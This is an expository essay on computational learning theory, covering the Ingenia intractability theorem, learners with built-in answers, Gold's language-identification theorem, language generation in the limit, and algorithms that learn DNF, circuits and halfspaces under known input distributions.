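$$\forall D\ \exists L:\ L \text{ succeeds on } D.$$

The Ingenia theorem shows that every efficient learner fails on at least one distribution, but each distribution may still have an efficient learner that succeeds on it.

Suppose the inputs are 100-bit strings and the target is the parity function that outputs 1 if positions 3, 17 and 58 contain an odd number of ones. One efficient learner ignores the examples and always outputs this function, so it makes no errors on any input distribution. There are 2^100 parity functions on 100 bits, one for each set of positions, and each has a learner like this. A learner with the wrong positions built in is right only half the time on uniform inputs, because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings.

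Parity functions also have a single algorithm that learns all of them, Gaussian elimination. By Servedio's formula, it needs about 7,400 examples when both tolerances are 0.01. However, if random noise flips a tenth of the outputs, theorists know of no efficient algorithm that works for every parity function. The noise doesn't affect the learner with positions 3, 17 and 58 built in.

The same reasoning applies to human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues stipulate that a short, fast program meets the pass mark. If there is only one distribution to handle, a learner can therefore succeed by printing that program whatever the data are. So AI-by-Learning cannot be intractable for one fixed distribution, although this gives no reason to think that anyone could write the program.

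Guerzhoy compares the theorem to calling one particular logical formula intractable because the general problem of satisfying formulas is NP-complete. He is right that this would be a mistake, but he suggests that showing the particular formula is hard would fix it. No single formula is hard in this sense, because for any formula some program prints the answer. His example of easy formulas, those with at most two variables per clause, is an infinite class that one fast algorithm solves.

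### When the inputs grow without limit

Intractability concerns how running time grows with input length n, so stating it properly requires a distribution for every n and one program that works for all of them. Building the answers into that program is harder than building in a single answer. Suppose there is one parity function for each n. If it always uses every third bit, a few lines of code can specify every function in the sequence. But if someone picks the positions for each n by tossing n coins, no finite program can contain all the choices, so a single program has to learn them from examples.

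A single sequence of distributions can therefore be hard to learn. For example, a secure cipher could have a new random key for each key length, and no single program could contain all the keys. But if we allow a separate program for each length, each program can contain the key for its length. Complexity theorists call an algorithm uniform if one program has to cover all lengths, and non-uniform if each length may have its own program.

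Whether the built-in answer works for human behaviour depends on how that behaviour continues as situations get longer. If one efficient program describes a person's responses to situations of any length, a learner can output that program, so the whole sequence is easy to learn. The sequence is hard only if the program keeps changing as situations grow, in a way that no fixed program could reproduce. Observing real people can't settle which is the case, because nobody lives long enough to respond to situations beyond a certain length.

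### Knowing the inputs but not the rule

Distribution-specific learning fixes the input distribution but not the target function. It is not trivial, because the learner still has to work for every target function in a class. In *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* (1991), Benedek and Itai found the exact condition under which a class is learnable in this setting.

Define the distance between two rules as the probability that they disagree on a random input. An ε-cover is a list of rules such that every rule in the class is within distance ε of something on the list. Benedek and Itai proved that a class is learnable under a known input distribution exactly when it has a finite ε-cover for every ε above zero. The learner picks the rule on the list that disagrees with the fewest examples. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) gives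 the number of examples that is enough as

$$m = \frac{48}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln N + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where N is the size of an ε/2-cover.

For parity functions on 100 uniformly random bits, the list needs 2^100 rules, since any two parity functions disagree on half of all inputs and no rule can be close to both. With both tolerances at 0.01, the bound is about 355,000 examples, far more than the 7,400 from Servedio's formula. *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* (Kulkarni, 1989) also states Benedek and Itai's lower bound, which comes to 100 examples here. A learner that knows the input distribution still needs data, unless it also has the target function built in.

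Kulkarni gives an example in which knowing the input distribution makes an otherwise unlearnable class easy to learn. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. One rule answers 1 everywhere, and each of the others answers 1 only on some finite list of numbers. This class has infinite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, so no learner can learn it on every input distribution. But if the inputs are uniform, a random number has probability zero of being on any given finite list, so "always 0" and "always 1" cover the class, and one example is enough to choose between them. A learner that outputs an arbitrary rule fitting the examples can still fail. If the true rule is "always 1", the rule that answers 1 only on the numbers seen so far also fits, but it is wrong on almost every new input.

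A class of rules can be unlearnable even when the input distribution is known. Suppose the input is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and the kth rule outputs its kth binary digit. There are infinitely many such rules and any two disagree half the time, so the class has no finite cover, and no fixed number of examples is enough for every rule. Yet each rule on its own can be learned by a learner with the right k built in.

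Benedek and Itai's condition concerns only the number of examples, so it neither supports nor contradicts the Ingenia theorem. Any class of rules on 100 bits is finite and so meets the condition, no matter how long it takes to search the cover.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Guerzhoy uses to introduce inductive bias, also depends on the range of cases it counts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with a learner that predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories, and each of the eight patterns of right and wrong predictions corresponds to exactly one of them. So any learner is right every day in one history, wrong on one day in three histories, wrong on two days in three histories, and wrong every day in one. Averaged over all eight, every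 learner has an error of one half.

The average gives every history the same weight. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows how strange this is with an unknown function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set. We observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But 19^16 functions fit the observations, and equal numbers of them map 0 to each of the 19 possible values.

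Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that weighting all targets equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, an assumption they see no reason to accept. David Wolpert, who proved the theorem in the 1990s, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that a learner's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of target functions. The theorem doesn't establish what that distribution is for human behaviour.

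Sterkenburg and Grünwald also state a weaker version that needs no weighting. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. To prove that another learner does well, they use one that always outputs the right rule for that situation, so the answer is again built in. This version therefore rules out a single learner that does well in every situation, while confirming that each situation has some learner that does well in it.

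### Answers that exist but nobody knows

Building the answer into the learner may seem like cheating. Nobody knows a program that behaves like a person, so Dr. Ingenia can't output one. Could a theorem take into account which programs people are able to find?

Cryptographers have the same difficulty with hash functions, which turn a string of any length into a string of fixed length. A hash function is good if nobody can find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. A short program that prints one must therefore exist, even though "us human beings might be unable to write the program down". So for every such function, some efficient algorithm outputs a collision. When cryptographers call a hash function good, they mean that nobody knows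 such an algorithm, which is very hard to state mathematically.

One of Rogaway's examples was SHA-1, which had no published collision at the time. Researchers published one in 2017, so anyone can now write the program that prints it, although that program had always existed in the mathematical sense.

The usual remedy is to choose the hash function at random from a large family, so that the adversary's program can't have the right collision built in. Rogaway finds this artificial, because nobody chose SHA-1 at random. He proposes that theorems should instead contain an explicit reduction, a procedure that converts any attack on a system using the hash function into a collision. Anyone who knew how to break the system would then also know a collision.

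The Ingenia proof contains an explicit reduction, but a learner that always prints the same human-like program does not help solve the hard instances in Hirahara's proof. Rogaway's remedy of giving an explicit reduction would therefore work here only if the reduction were to learning from real human data, and nobody has found one.

Van Rooij and colleagues also cannot easily exclude learners that nobody knows how to write, because they let Ingenia use any method. But the objection does limit what the built-in answer shows. Intractability, in the standard sense, is the wrong concept for a single distribution with a known kind of solution, though finding that solution could still be hard.

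Ebtekar and colleagues measure how much of the answer a predictor already contains by comparing it with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. They give Solomonoff induction all the information available beforehand and prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. For a randomly chosen parity function on 100 bits, that advantage is at most about 100 bits, the information in 100 coin tosses. This makes precise the sense in which a built-in answer is cheating, but the result cannot show whether an efficient learner could find the answer, because Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computing time.

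### Between one distribution and all of them

A hardness theorem about all samplable distributions shows little about human data, and a single fixed distribution can't be hard to learn because a learner can have the answer built in. A useful theorem needs a defined set of distributions that is too large for a learner to have every answer built in, but has few enough members unlike human data that failure on the set would be informative. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) finds a similar dilemma in definitions of AGI as a universal problem solver. Unrestricted tasks include undecidable ones, so no such system can exist, and once the tasks are restricted, the meaning of the definition depends entirely on the restriction.

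Theorists have defined such sets of input distributions. Bartlett and Williamson (1991), in *Investigating the Distribution Assumptions in the Pac Learning Model*, argue that requiring success on every distribution is too stringent, and instead require the distributions to meet a "reasonableness" criterion. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) considers input distributions that a program of a given length can sample within a given time. There are at most 2^1,000 such distributions for programs 1,000 bits long. A theorem about human behaviour would also have to restrict the target functions.

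It is hard to tell which of these sets are learnable, even with unlimited computing time. Benedek and Itai conjectured that a class of rules is learnable over a set of input distributions whenever the sizes of the covers have a common upper bound. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues report in *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023) that Dudley and colleagues refuted this and that nobody has found the correct condition. Dughmi and Pour describe in *Relatively Smart* (2026) an extreme construction by Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi. In it, a learner that knows the input distribution can learn any rule in the class from a modest number of examples, but every learner without that knowledge does little better than guessing in at least one case.

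Learning can be difficult because the learner may be unable to tell which distribution it faces. In a simpler case from Dughmi and Pour, every rule gives the same output on all but a few inputs. Say 100 of 10,000 inputs are exceptions. If all inputs are equally likely, a learner can always predict the output from the first example it sees and be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. If half of the inputs it meets are exceptions, this strategy will be wrong half the time. The learner needs on the order of 100 inputs to check whether all inputs are equally likely.

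Even with a well-chosen set, the theorem would have to go beyond worst-case hardness and show that learners fail on most of the set, or that all its members are about equally hard. Cryptographers achieve the first by choosing keys at random. Doing the same for human behaviour would require a probability distribution over the ways people might have behaved, which van Rooij and colleagues do not provide.

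## How did the same dispute go over language learning?

Linguists and psychologists had a similar dispute about how children learn to speak. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold proved that for certain broad classes of languages, no learner can identify every member from hearing its sentences alone. His proof requires the learner to succeed however the sentences are presented, including in orders designed to mislead. Many cognitive scientists took the theorem as evidence that children are born knowing something about grammar. Critics replied that no child hears sentences in such orders.

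### Gold's model

In this model, a language is a set of sentences, and the learner knows in advance a class of languages that includes the one it must learn. The learner sees a text, which is an endless sequence of the language's sentences in which each one appears at least once. Nobody tells it which sentences are ungrammatical or whether its guesses are right. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language, and it "identifies the language in the limit" if from some point on it always guesses the right one. It has no deadline and need not know when it has succeeded.

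To identify a whole class C, a single learner must do this for every language in C and every text:

$$\exists\,\text{learner}\ \ \forall L \in C\ \ \forall\,\text{text of } L\ \ \exists t:\ \text{from } t \text{ on, the learner guesses } L.$$

A class containing only one language is trivial to learn. Johnson (2004) makes this point in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* against psychologists who thought Gold had shown that individual languages are unlearnable. A class containing only one data distribution is trivial in the same way.

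Unlike the Ingenia theorem, Gold's theorem doesn't depend on computing time. Gold considered only computable learners, but Johnson's version of the proof covers any function from sequences of sentences to guesses, so even unlimited computing power would not help.

### A text that misleads every learner

Suppose the only word is "ha". Let L₁ contain just the sentence "ha", let L₂ contain "ha" and "ha ha", and let Lₙ contain every sentence of up to n words. These languages are all finite. Let L∞ be the infinite language that contains "ha" sentences of every length.

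If the class includes only finite languages, the learner can guess the set of sentences it has heard so far. Every sentence of a finite language eventually turns up, and once they all have, the guess stays right. But the same learner never identifies L∞, because it guesses only finite sets.

Could a cleverer learner identify both L∞ and all the finite languages? Johnson's proof imagines an adversary who chooses the text as follows:

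1. The adversary repeats "ha" until the learner guesses L₁. The learner must do this eventually, because "ha" repeated forever is a text of L₁.
2. The adversary then presents both sentences of L₂ until the learner guesses L₂.
3. The adversary goes on to L₃, L₄ and so on in the same way.

If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess, the adversary stays at that stage forever, and the learner fails on a finite language. If the learner makes every expected guess, the text includes "ha" sentences of every length, so it is a text of L∞, but the learner has changed its guess infinitely often and never settled on L∞. The proof only needs such a text to exist, so the adversary doesn't need to know what the learner is guessing.

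Gold proved the same for any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Such classes include the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, and every larger class that linguists commonly use to describe grammar. The individual languages need not be complicated, as L∞ shows. Inductive bias does not help, since a learner that prefers simple or restrictive languages is still a function from sentences to guesses.

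### The argument for innate grammar

Adults rarely correct children's grammar, and children tend to ignore the corrections they get. Johnson gives the example of a child who believes that "Kicked Mary the boy" is an English sentence. Everything the child hears is compatible with this belief, so it is hard to see how the child could give it up.

Johnson reconstructs the argument from Gold's theorem to innate knowledge. If children put no limits on the languages they consider, the theorem applies to them and they cannot learn. But children do learn, so they must limit the languages they consider. The limits seem too specific to language, and children need them too early, for children to have learned them from experience, so the limits must be innate.

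Johnson's main objection is that the argument uses "learn" in two senses. In the everyday sense, nearly all normal children in nearly all normal surroundings acquire something close enough to the local language within about five years. He cites an estimate that this takes about 4.3 million sentences. In Gold's sense, a learner must identify the language exactly, from every text, within some finite time, however long. The theorem concerns Gold's sense, but the observation that children do learn is true only in the everyday sense, and neither sense implies the other. Johnson compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but is not a problem for actual calculators.

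This resembles Guerzhoy's objection about the two meanings of D. In both disputes, researchers prove something about all possible data and then apply it to the data that people produce.

Gold suggested three possible explanations for how children learn language despite his result, quoted in Heinz (2010), *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*. The class of possible human languages may be much smaller than linguists' models allow, children may receive corrections that nobody has noticed, or the texts that can occur may be restricted. Believers in innate grammar adopted the first explanation, while most of the mathematical replies relied on the third.

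### Random sentences

Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, replaced the adversary with chance. He assumed that a probabilistic grammar, which gives each sentence a probability, produces the sentences independently of one another. His learner starts with a prior probability P(G) for each grammar G and, after hearing sentences s₁ to sₖ, guesses the grammar with the highest value of

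$$P(G)\prod_{j=1}^{k} P(s_j \mid G).$$

Suppose that in L∞ a sentence of n words has probability 1/2ⁿ. One sentence in eight is longer than three words, and the chance that 100 sentences include none of these is about 1 in 630,000. A learner that has heard 100 sentences of at most three words therefore has strong evidence against L∞. But Gold's adversary can present 100 short sentences from any language that contains them, so in Gold's setting the absence of long sentences is not evidence against L∞.

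Horning's assumption makes misleading texts very improbable but does not exclude them. He proved that for any ε above zero, the probability of guessing anything other than the best grammar eventually stays below ε. He called independent sampling "the really strong condition" among his assumptions, and thought it suited some applications and clearly failed in others.

The idea that children learn from what they don't hear was already familiar to linguists. Clark and Lappin (2009) quote Noam Chomsky, the best-known defender of innate grammar, who suggested in 1981 that the absence of an expected structure could serve as "a kind of 'negative evidence'". They add that they know of no formal model that gets a positive result by using this evidence explicitly, but that the positive results come from general probabilistic models of convergence. Johnson is right that such evidence cannot overcome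 Gold's theorem, but only because the theorem includes texts in which absence is uninformative.

### Does randomness help by itself?

According to Heinz, Dana Angluin showed in 1988 that probability did not make the difference. A learner that must succeed with probability above two thirds, on sentences drawn at random from a completely arbitrary distribution, can identify only the classes that were already identifiable from Gold's texts. In her words, such input "gives no greater power than the ability to flip coins".

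The "ha" languages show why. An adversary who can't choose the order of the sentences can still choose their probabilities. It could give sentences of more than three words a total probability of one in a trillion, those of more than four words a far smaller one, and so on. At each stage the learner will very probably have settled on a finite language before it hears a longer sentence, so the random text will be much like the one Gold's adversary produced.

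Angluin also proved that if the distributions come from a family that a program can list and approximately compute, some learner succeeds on every language whose sentences a program can list. Heinz concludes that restricting the data makes learning possible, and he criticises several textbooks and papers for crediting statistics instead. Gold had already proved a version without probabilities, in which a learner can identify all these languages if a program of a certain limited kind fixes the order of the sentences.

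The learner may not need to know the exact distribution. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) proposes a scheme in which the learner only has to compute a lower bound on how often each sentence occurs in each language. For example, if "ha ha ha ha" makes up at least 1 per cent of the sentences in L∞, the chance of not hearing it in 1,000 sentences is at most about 1 in 23,000.

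### An ideal learner

*'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) weakened the assumptions about the data much further. In its model, a computer program that can toss coins produces everything the learner hears. Each sentence may depend on all the earlier ones, which Horning did not allow. The learner predicts each next word by Solomonoff induction, which weights programs by their length. This weighting gives the universal distribution.

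They prove that the expected number of predictions that break the grammar has a finite limit even if the input never ends. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that produces the language, the average number of such errors over n words is at most

$$\frac{K}{n \ln 2}.$$

With K at one million bits, this is about 1.4 errors per thousand words after a billion words.

Chater and Vitányi discuss a textbook that argues that children must be born with the rule that excludes "Who do you think that will win?", because nobody tells them the sentence is wrong. They reply that a learner who kept expecting such sentences would go on making prediction errors forever, which their theorem rules out. Their learner need not agree with its teachers about every possible sentence. A disagreement about a sentence of ten billion words hardly counts, because nobody will ever say it,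 though Gold's criterion would treat that disagreement as a failure.

Heinz objects that nobody has shown that a fixed, computable process produces the speech a child hears, since what people say depends on much besides language. This is a serious objection to Horning's assumption that sentences are independent of one another. It is weaker against Chater and Vitányi, because the process they assume can include the speakers' circumstances as well as their grammar.

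### The cost in computing time

A better reply from defenders of restrictions on grammar is that these learners work only in principle. Chater and Vitányi concede that no computer could carry out their learner's calculations exactly, that their results assume as much data as the learner needs, and that they have not shown that children can learn this way. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) suggests applying the approach to single constructions, where researchers could test it.

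Horning's learner is computable but slow, because it has to consider every grammar at least as simple as the one it chooses. In one of his examples, the learner chooses a two-rule grammar from ten short strings of a's and b's. Several hundred to a few thousand grammars are at least as simple as this one, and only about 20 of them fit the strings. For grammars two or three times as complex, Horning expected the number of candidates to reach millions or billions. Heinz says Angluin's learner is not feasible either.

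This limits what we can conclude about the Ingenia theorem from the history of Gold's theorem. AI-by-Learning already assumes independent samples from distributions that a program can draw from, much like the restrictions that solved Gold's problem, so only computing time is at issue. To avoid the Ingenia theorem in the same way, critics need a restriction on the data that makes learning fast, which computability alone does not do.

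Heinz prefers Gold's first suggestion, to restrict which languages the learner must be able to learn. Researchers have found efficient learners for some infinite classes that include patterns from natural language, and some of these learners succeed on every text. Gold's theorem does not apply to these classes because they leave out some finite languages. A learner that jumps to L∞ after hearing "ha" and "ha ha" is very fast, but it can never learn L₂. Heinz thinks that people generalise in this way too. He doubts that children could learn a rule that puts adjectives after the noun when there is an even number of them and before it when there is an odd number, though Chater and Vitányi's learner eventually would.

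### Producing sentences without identifying the language

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) keep Gold's adversary but require the learner only to produce sentences of the language, not to identify it. From some point on, every sentence it produces must be correct and must not have appeared in the text. They prove that one algorithm can do this for every text and any list of infinite languages, even an endless one. The algorithm only needs a way to check whether a given sentence belongs to a given language on the list.

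Their simplest example uses whole numbers as sentences. Each language is an evenly spaced sequence of numbers that continues forever in one direction or both. Gold's adversary can still keep the learner from identifying the language by showing more and more consecutive numbers and adding a lower one each time the learner guesses that the sequence has a lowest member. But the learner can easily produce new members. After seeing 5 and 8, it can safely answer 11, 14, 17 and so on, because these numbers belong to the language whether the spacing is 3 or 1.

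The general algorithm goes through the list of languages in order and discards any that lack a sentence already seen. It can't simply use the first remaining language, because if that language contains the true one plus other sentences, the text will never rule it out. So the algorithm looks for "critical" languages, which are remaining languages contained in every remaining language earlier on the list. Only finitely many languages come before the true one, and the text eventually rules out all those that do not contain it. From then on, the true language is critical, and it contains any critical language further down the list. At step t, the algorithm uses the last critical language among the first t on the list. Once t is large enough, this is either the true language or part of it, so every new sentence the algorithm generates is correct.

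The disadvantage is that the algorithm may produce only a small part of the language. In the example, it might never output 6, even if the true language contains every whole number. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines the trade-off between hallucination (output outside the language) and mode collapse (output with too little variety). *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) continues this work for texts that contain only part of the language.

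In AI-by-Learning, too, the learner must produce acceptable output but doesn't have to identify the process behind it. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can choose which sentences to produce, whereas Dr. Ingenia's program has to respond to whatever situation arises. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also extend their result to a setting where an adversary supplies the beginning of a sentence and the algorithm completes it, which brings the two tasks closer together.

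Their theorem gives no general limit on how long success takes. For a finite list of languages, a fixed number of different sentences is always enough. For an infinite list, *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that the time may depend on both the language and the order of the text. Zhao (2026) reports in *Why Code, Why Now* that later researchers found computational barriers to generation even for simple classes of languages.

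## When does knowing the input distribution make a hard problem easy?

Some restrictions on the inputs make learning fast. In the clearest examples, simple algorithms can learn a class of rules when the inputs are uniformly random, but apparently no efficient learner can predict those rules better than chance when the inputs are arbitrary.

### Rules with many patterns

The three-pattern spam rules described earlier are small formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an "or" of any number of conjunctions. Valiant's method learns them in polynomial time if the number of patterns is fixed in advance. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) gives evidence that no efficient method exists once the number of patterns can grow slightly faster than log n, where n is the number of words. On some input distribution, every efficient learner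 would then do hardly better than tossing a coin, with an error above $1/2 - 1/n^c$ for any fixed c, whatever form its answer takes.

Their evidence depends on an assumption about K-SAT formulas, which are lists of constraints on K variables each. A random formula with many constraints almost certainly has no solution, but this is hard to confirm. They assume that no efficient algorithm can recognise most such formulas as unsolvable without ever rejecting a solvable one, even when the number of constraints is n raised to a power that grows with K. This average-case assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. An earlier assumption in the same line of research lasted about a year before Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted it, according to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015). The 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT do not refute the newer assumption, because they take more than polynomial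 time.

The proof turns a K-SAT formula into a set of labelled examples. If the formula has a solution, some DNF rule fits them all. If the formula is random, the labels are so scattered that almost certainly no rule a fast learner could output fits most of them. This is because a fast learner sees few examples and can output only a limited number of rules. As in the earlier reductions, checking whether the learner's rule fits most of the examples then tells the two cases apart. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2025) says that hardness proofs for simple classes generally work this way, by embedding a hard problem in the input distribution.

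Suppose each of 100 words appears in half of all messages, independently of the others. A pattern with 14 conditions then matches only one message in 16,384. If a rule has 100 patterns, we can delete every pattern with 14 or more conditions and change the output on at most about 0.6 per cent of messages. This does not work with arbitrary inputs, because a pattern with 50 conditions might match half of all messages.

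Karsten Verbeurgt used this fact in 1990 to learn DNF formulas on uniform inputs in nearly polynomial time. The exponent of n in the running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of patterns divided by ε. In the example, the learner has about 6 × 10^19 short patterns to consider, compared with 5 × 10^47 conjunctions in all. The number of short patterns is still too large in practice, but it grows much more slowly as words are added.

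### The low-degree algorithm

*Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability* (Linial, Mansour and Nisan, 1993) gives a more general method, which learns constant-depth circuits. These are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers. DNF formulas are two-layer circuits, so the evidence that they are hard to learn on arbitrary inputs applies to constant-depth circuits too.

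The method writes a rule as a sum of parity functions. Let the output f(x) be −1 for spam and +1 for legitimate mail. For any set S of words, let $\chi_S(x)$ be +1 if the message contains an even number of the words in S, and −1 if it contains an odd number. Every rule is then a weighted sum

$$f(x)=\sum_S \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)],$$

where the average is over uniform inputs. The coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is the share of messages on which f and $\chi_S$ agree minus the share on which they disagree. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1.

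For example, the rule "spam if the message contains both *prize* and *transfer*" has only four nonzero coefficients, each equal to 1/2 or −1/2. They belong to the empty set, each of the two words alone, and the pair, so all the rule's squared weight is on sets of at most two words.

Linial and colleagues proved that constant-depth circuits have something close to this property. If a circuit has M gates in d layers, the squared weight on sets of more than t words is at most $2M \cdot 2^{-t^{1/d}/20}$. A learner can therefore ignore large sets:

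1. It chooses a maximum set size k, called the degree, and lists every set of up to k words.
2. For each set S, it averages $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over the examples to get an estimate $a_S$ of the coefficient.
3. For a new message, it adds up $a_S\chi_S(x)$ over all the listed sets and outputs the sign of the total.

When the total has the wrong sign, it differs from f(x) by at least 1, so the share of mistakes is at most the average squared difference. That average equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. A coefficient the learner leaves out counts as an error of its full size.

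With 100 words and degree 2, there is one empty set, 100 single words and 4,950 pairs, or 5,051 coefficients. To estimate them all to within 0.002 with 95 per cent confidence, a standard bound on averages requires

$$m = \frac{2}{0.002^2}\,\ln\frac{2 \times 5{,}051}{0.05} \approx 6.1 \text{ million}$$

examples. The estimates then add at most 5,051 × 0.002², or about 0.02, to the squared error. So the learner gets at most 2 per cent of messages wrong if the rule is the one about *prize* and *transfer*. For other rules, the bound is 2 per cent plus the squared weight on sets of three or more words. Six million examples are a tiny sample of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible messages.

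The running time is quasi-polynomial, which means the exponent of n is a power of the logarithm of n. The 1993 bound is also useful only for extremely large inputs. For a two-layer circuit with 100 gates, it limits the weight on large sets to below 1 per cent only when those sets have more than about 82,000 words, so it guarantees nothing about a list of 100 words. Later researchers have sharpened the bound.

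The bound on large sets assumes uniform inputs. Different parity functions are also uncorrelated on uniform inputs, so the learner can estimate each coefficient separately. If two words usually appear together, estimating the coefficients separately counts the same information twice. Polynomial regression avoids this by fitting all the coefficients at once, and it doesn't require the learner to know the input distribution.

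### Halfspaces with corrupted labels

A halfspace is a rule that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Many spam filters work this way. If some halfspace fits all the labels, a learner can find one in polynomial time on any input distribution.

The problem becomes much harder if some labels are wrong and nobody knows which. The learner's error must then be at most ε above that of the best halfspace. Theorists call this agnostic learning, and it suits mail that people label inconsistently. Under the K-SAT assumption, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed that it is intractable for arbitrary input distributions. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached the same conclusion by assuming that it is hard to find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids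 of points in many dimensions.

If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), polynomial regression takes time $n^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in n for any fixed ε, but at ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100 before constants and logarithms, so the algorithm isn't fast in practice. Tiegel's assumption also implies that no algorithm can be much faster. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) studies the hardness of the same problem for halfspaces whose threshold is zero.

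Accepting slightly more error removes most of this running time. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, cite a 2015 algorithm by Daniely that achieves an error of (1 + μ)opt + ε on Gaussian inputs, for any fixed μ above zero, in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. If the best halfspace missorts 5 per cent of the mail, this algorithm with μ = 0.1 can achieve an error of 5.5 per cent plus ε.

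### Inputs that reveal the rule

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) studies a case where, unlike in the earlier examples, the input distribution depends on the target function. The target is the parity of k out of n input bits, where k is odd and the learner doesn't know which bits matter. When the inputs are uniformly distributed, no single relevant bit is correlated with the output, which makes parities hard to learn by gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks.

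Daniely and Malach change half of the examples so that the k relevant bits are either all ones or all zeros, with equal probability, while the other bits remain random. Because k is odd, the output in these examples equals the shared value of the relevant bits. Each relevant bit therefore matches the output in 75 per cent of all examples, while every other bit matches it in 50 per cent. In 1,000 examples, a relevant bit matches about 750 times and any other bit about 500 times, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

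They proved that a two-layer network can use this difference. The first step of gradient descent gives the relevant bits large weights in some of the network's units and leaves the weights on the other bits close to zero. Later steps combine these units into the parity function. They also proved that a linear rule built on a fixed list of features needs either exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. The guarantee for the network covers only k up to a constant times the tenth root of n, and that root is about four when n is a million.

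Here the inputs contain a clue to the answer, and a learner could find the relevant bits by counting how often bits match. Human data may contain similar clues, for instance when a teacher starts with easy cases. But Daniely and Malach's theorem assumes one particular clue and doesn't show how common such clues are.

### Correlated inputs

An obvious objection to all these results, which theorists accept, is that real data are neither uniform nor Gaussian. Blanc and colleagues write that much of the richness of real data comes from correlations between features. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues, 2026) describes uniform and Gaussian inputs as "rarely practically motivated".

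In 1991, Furst, Jackson and Smith extended the low-degree algorithm to independent bits with unequal probabilities. Chandrasekaran and colleagues now extend it to Ising models, in which some pairs of bits are linked and tend to agree or to disagree. If the links are weak enough, constant-depth circuits, halfspaces and several other classes take about as long to learn as on uniform inputs. The researchers show that if a rule's output rarely changes when a few randomly chosen bits are redrawn from their distribution given the other bits, the rule is close to a low-degree polynomial, so regression can find it. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra supplied the central idea in September 2026, and the researchers simplified the proof with help from it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

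*Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers constant-depth circuits on networks of any shape with a limited number of links per bit. For Ising models with up to four links per bit, it requires that two linked bits, considered on their own, agree at most about 53 per cent of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues allow about 67 per cent in such networks. Words in English can depend on each other far more strongly. For example, "Angeles" nearly always follows "Los".

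Another approach divides a complicated distribution into simple parts. Suppose that a few yes-or-no questions about single bits, such as whether a message contains "invoice", sort the mail into groups that are each close to uniform. If d questions in a row are enough, a 2025 method by Blanc and colleagues can convert a polynomial-time learner for uniform inputs into one for the whole mailbox that takes time $n^{O(d)}$. This method needs only ordinary random examples, while their earlier one, from *Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2023), generally had to request extra samples from chosen parts of the distribution.

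They also prove that random examples are not enough to discover the right division. The new method instead picks the division that gives the best predictions on examples set aside for testing, so the learner can benefit from a simple structure in the inputs without identifying it. The running time depends on d, which is 0 for uniform inputs and can be as high as n for arbitrary ones. With 100 words, n^d is 10^10 when d is five questions and 10^40 when d is twenty. The theorem does not establish how large d is for mail or speech.

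### Checking the assumption

An algorithm that relies on an assumption about the inputs can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose an algorithm that assumes Gaussian inputs returns a halfspace that missorts 30 per cent of the mail. The labels may be so unreliable that no halfspace does better, or the inputs may not be Gaussian and the algorithm missed a better one. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) calls this a major and often overlooked problem with agnostic learning.

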